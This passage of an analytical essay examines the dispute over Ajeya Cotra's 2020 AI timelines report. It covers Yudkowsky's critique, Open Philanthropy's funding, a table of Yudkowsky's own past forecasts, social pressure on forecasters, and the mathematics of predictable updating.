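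The former Berkeley researcher partly agreed with Yudkowsky's description, saying that "~30 year median timelines" and a roughly 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the foundation's beliefs around 2020, if one had to ascribe beliefs to an organisation. But these beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research, for the reason Shlegeris gave. The researcher once asked a member of staff for an opinion and got no answer, because the foundation didn't want the people it funded to adopt its beliefs.

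MacAskill remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued for timelines of five years. He thought their timelines were too short but their views on scale were remarkably insightful. Close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, among others, had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another participant described a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously and insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so openly would persuade others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

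Together, these replies meet Yudkowsky's first test fairly well. They rely on memory, and Shlegeris said he had backed up only some of his claims, but several people with different connections to the foundation agree that short-timeline scenarios shaped the grants. The replies meet the second test less well, because if the advisers insisted on confidentiality, the public heard about 2050 from Cotra's report and much less about what the advisers themselves expected. In an earlier discussion, one defender of the report had said that reading it lengthened their own timelines, while perhaps shortening other people's.

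Yudkowsky did not accept the funding evidence as an answer. He replied that researchers who know their funder thinks AI is distant and probably survivable tend to write papers that do harm, and that only ChatGPT had got people to listen. Shlegeris asked whether this meant the facts he had just supplied had never mattered to Yudkowsky's argument. The question was fair because Yudkowsky had asked who influenced the funding and was now arguing about whether the funding had helped.

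Karnofsky distinguished how good a forecast is from how good the decisions based on it are, and gave examples of advice he was glad to have ignored. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted the foundation to put more into alignment research and less into policy. Some had wanted it to treat the amount of money it gave away as a goal in itself. He would not want more of that attitude even if he assumed AGI was a year away.

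Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's critique was probably right but found his verdict too harsh. In footnotes to the 2020 report, Cotra noted that advisers she respected expected AI sooner, and many effective altruists at the time had longer timelines than she did. She then published a large correction within two years. The commenter asked whether organizations can be hopeless if they take "only 2 years to update significantly in the right direction." The correction was Cotra's own, not the foundation's, but it is evidence against the idea that nobody there could change their mind before ChatGPT.

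### Kokotajlo's version of the spreadsheet

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he valued Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, since Kokotajlo regarded it as built on Cotra's. The reader remembered Kokotajlo saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on her shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he still saw it that way. Another participant thought this gave Cotra far too much credit, because Kokotajlo's later models had so little in common with hers.

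Yudkowsky objected that a method that produces either 2030 or 2050, depending on who chooses the inputs, only disguises an intuition. He said he could accept the report if the foundation had labelled it as obviously wrong but perhaps useful to somebody later. He also couldn't imagine anything sound being built on it, and would reject an argument for short timelines that used it. Kokotajlo was content for intuition to play a central part, and uses a model to state and refine his intuitions.

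A third commenter compared Cotra's formula to the Drake equation, which multiplies factors to estimate how many civilisations exist in the galaxy. Drake's own inputs gave between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations, but nobody has found one. That could be the fault of the inputs rather than the equation. The commenter thought the genome and evolution anchors were nonsense but saw nothing wrong with the formula.

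Yudkowsky's objection is a reasonable warning about how much to trust such a model, but it also weakens his claim that events have vindicated the critique. If the framework can give 2030 as easily as 2050, then Cotra's date was late because of her inputs, not the framework. Someone who accepted every premise Yudkowsky attacked could have corrected those inputs.

### Yudkowsky's own dates

One commenter defended Cotra by comparing her record with that of her critic. Yudkowsky has named or implied dates several times:

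| When | What he said | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | His project's AI would far surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | "Only a guess", and dependent on funding |
| 2017 | AI will kill everyone by 1 January 2030 | An even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, partly a joke |
| December 2021 | His behaviour implies a median "well before 2050" | Declined to name a year |
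| December 2022 | AGI will take "*surprisingly* long from here", but children conceived now "may have a fair chance" of seeing kindergarten | A guess on Twitter, partly a joke |

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career and has not obviously learned from the failed ones. A defender replied that Yudkowsky presented the earliest forecast as a guess, and that he made it more than twenty years ago, when he was college-aged.

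Yudkowsky's later statements are hard to interpret. He wrote that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view, but Cotra seems to have taken it to mean that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above two-thirds, a figure he had never stated. His December 2022 tweet was meant to cool the excitement about ChatGPT, and in it he guessed that scaling ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI. A child conceived that month would start kindergarten around September 2028, so "surprisingly long" may have meant about six years.

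The commenter took Yudkowsky's median for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone to be 2028 to 2030, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for the same thing would have been about 2056. The commenter scored the dispute for Yudkowsky if such an AI arrives before 2037 and for Cotra if it arrives later. The commenter gave the earlier period a 55% chance, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. A cutoff halfway between the two medians, at about 2042, would favour Yudkowsky more.

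Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He replied that "you can do better by saying 'I don't know'" than by saying many wrong things, and that this had been his real answer to Cotra. He had told her that her dates were too late only because she could fairly ask which way he thought she was wrong. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky had attacked 2050 repeatedly and fiercely but had hardly ever objected in public to forecasts of 2027. Yudkowsky said he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He had also disliked the title *AI 2027* but had expected a complaint to achieve nothing. Kokotajlo told him that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible mistake on his part.

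Yudkowsky's only explicit probability that can be scored is the 16% chance he gave AI of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by two to one.

Saying "I don't know" is reasonable and follows from claim 3, but it doesn't justify calling 2050 foolish, which requires confidence in a much earlier date. A reader familiar with Yudkowsky's writing took his 2021 statement to mean a median of 2045 at the latest and more likely 2040. Cotra's report gave about a 25% chance by 2040, so whether AI arrives by then would not separate the two forecasters by much. If it does, Yudkowsky's implied 50% will have been twice the probability Cotra gave that outcome. If it doesn't, her 75% will have been one and a half times his 50%.

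### Social pressure

Yudkowsky thinks that Open Philanthropy's staff arrived at their dates by balancing the reactions of people whose opinions they cared about. He says the staff were earnest but did not realise how hard it is to form beliefs about AI that are independent of "what plays well with our funders and friends". He therefore counts only opinions from before ChatGPT, because afterwards people no longer lost much respect for having short timelines.

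There is some evidence of social pressure. Cotra described such pressures on herself in 2022, and the advisers at the private talk in 2018 kept their views to themselves. One participant had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared losing credibility if it was too close to MIRI. The same person recalled that the foundation's report on a grant to MIRI gave a possible range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and said the foundation chose the lowest figure because of the signal the grant would send.

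The timing fits less well with the idea that the foundation mainly wanted respectability, because Cotra moved to 2040 and Davidson's model took shape before ChatGPT changed the public mood. A foundation with that aim could also have stayed much closer to conventional opinion. The superforecasters of 2022 expected slower progress than its staff did, and Karnofsky remembered his range for 2036 as a large bet on fast progress compared with what most people believed.

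Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had guessed which direction of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted. As evidence, he said that its contest for essays challenging its views had given all the prize money to arguments for later dates or lower risk. Open Philanthropy warned readers of the contest results not to assume that the winners reflected its settled research preferences. It also said that it had not specifically funded the superforecasters' tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, although it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' later work that December. Yudkowsky had said that the superforecasters gave AI a 1% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, but a reader who checked the tournament report found that they gave at least 5%. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

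Steinhardt added that Open Philanthropy had paid for his 2021 forecasting contest. Those forecasters also greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but so did nearly everyone else he consulted, so the error was more likely a shared misjudgment than an attempt to please the funder.

A larger weakness is that social pressure can explain almost any forecast. One participant pointed out that a respectable foundation might instead want superforecasters to be *more* extreme than itself, so that its own views looked moderate. Readers of Alexander's audit mentioned an opposite bias, since people who hope to live to see AGI have a reason to forecast it early. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff answered a similar charge about "polite company" by describing a pessimistic personal view of superintelligence that went back to 2010. Outsiders cannot check one person's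 account of a private belief. Another reader wished that people would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of any belief they have to keep secret, so that they could later prove what they had thought.

Social pressure probably influenced what people said in public, and it may have influenced how far Cotra rounded her inputs. But social pressure doesn't explain the size of the error, because the only substantial study of algorithmic progress in deep learning available to her would have given a late date even without the rounding.

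### Moving in a known direction

Cotra and Karnofsky both moved their dates earlier, which may suggest that they should have seen the change coming. Carlsmith, who had also raised the 5% estimate that Yudkowsky attacks, discusses the rule behind this suspicion in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. If a forecaster already knows which way the evidence will move a probability on average, the probability is wrong today.

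For example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2036. She thinks next year's results will probably be good. There is an 80% chance that they will raise her estimate to 35%, and a 20% chance that they will disappoint her and cut it to 10%. Her average future estimate is

$$0.8 \times 35\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 30\%$$

so she has no reason to change it now. If disappointing results would cut it only to 25%, the average would be 33%, and she should say 33% today.

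She can therefore think a rise is likely without being biased, as long as the rare falls are large enough to balance the frequent rises. If the same pattern repeats, with a 20% chance each year of a fall of 20 percentage points, she has a 51% chance of three rises in a row. Someone who saw only those three years might accuse her of learning too slowly, even though she had made no mistake.

A single large move proves little as well. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p* has a limited chance of ever reaching a higher probability *q*:

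$$P(\text{ever reaching } q) \;\leq\; \frac{p}{q}$$

A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* will later raise it to *q* or higher at most *p/q* of the time, because the event must happen in at least a share *q* of the cases where she does. Cotra's probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, a move a calibrated forecaster could make up to 43% of the time. Karnofsky went from "at least 10%" to more than 50%. If his real figure was 10%, the chance of that was at most one in five, which is surprising but not damning. The two moves are also not independent, because Cotra and Karnofsky worked together and saw the same evidence.

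The rule applies to probabilities, not medians. If nothing else changes, each year without transformative AI pushes the median later, so Cotra needed enough evidence to outweigh that shift before her median could move earlier.

A long series of revisions in one direction would be stronger evidence of slow learning, but the record is more mixed than it looks from the headline dates. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress on most benchmarks. Another forecaster's median date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July. A forecast should move in roughly this way when some new evidence points to earlier dates and some to later ones.

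The best evidence that the 2020 dates broke the rule is what the forecasters said about them at the time. Cotra suspected in 2022 that she was revising too slowly. A forecaster who believes that can predict the direction of her next revision, and she should keep revising until she no longer believes it. Cotra had had access to the report's aggressive scenario, with a median of 2040, since 2020. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists it alongside a conservative scenario with a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036.

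Karnofsky's case is clearer. He had lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2060 to 50% because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. Lowering it was legitimate if striking claims usually turn out to be wrong, but a predictable error if he was only being cautious in public. He had also written that Cotra's report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. Yudkowsky was right that someone could have identified the direction of the error in 2021, but Karnofsky had done so before the critique came out.
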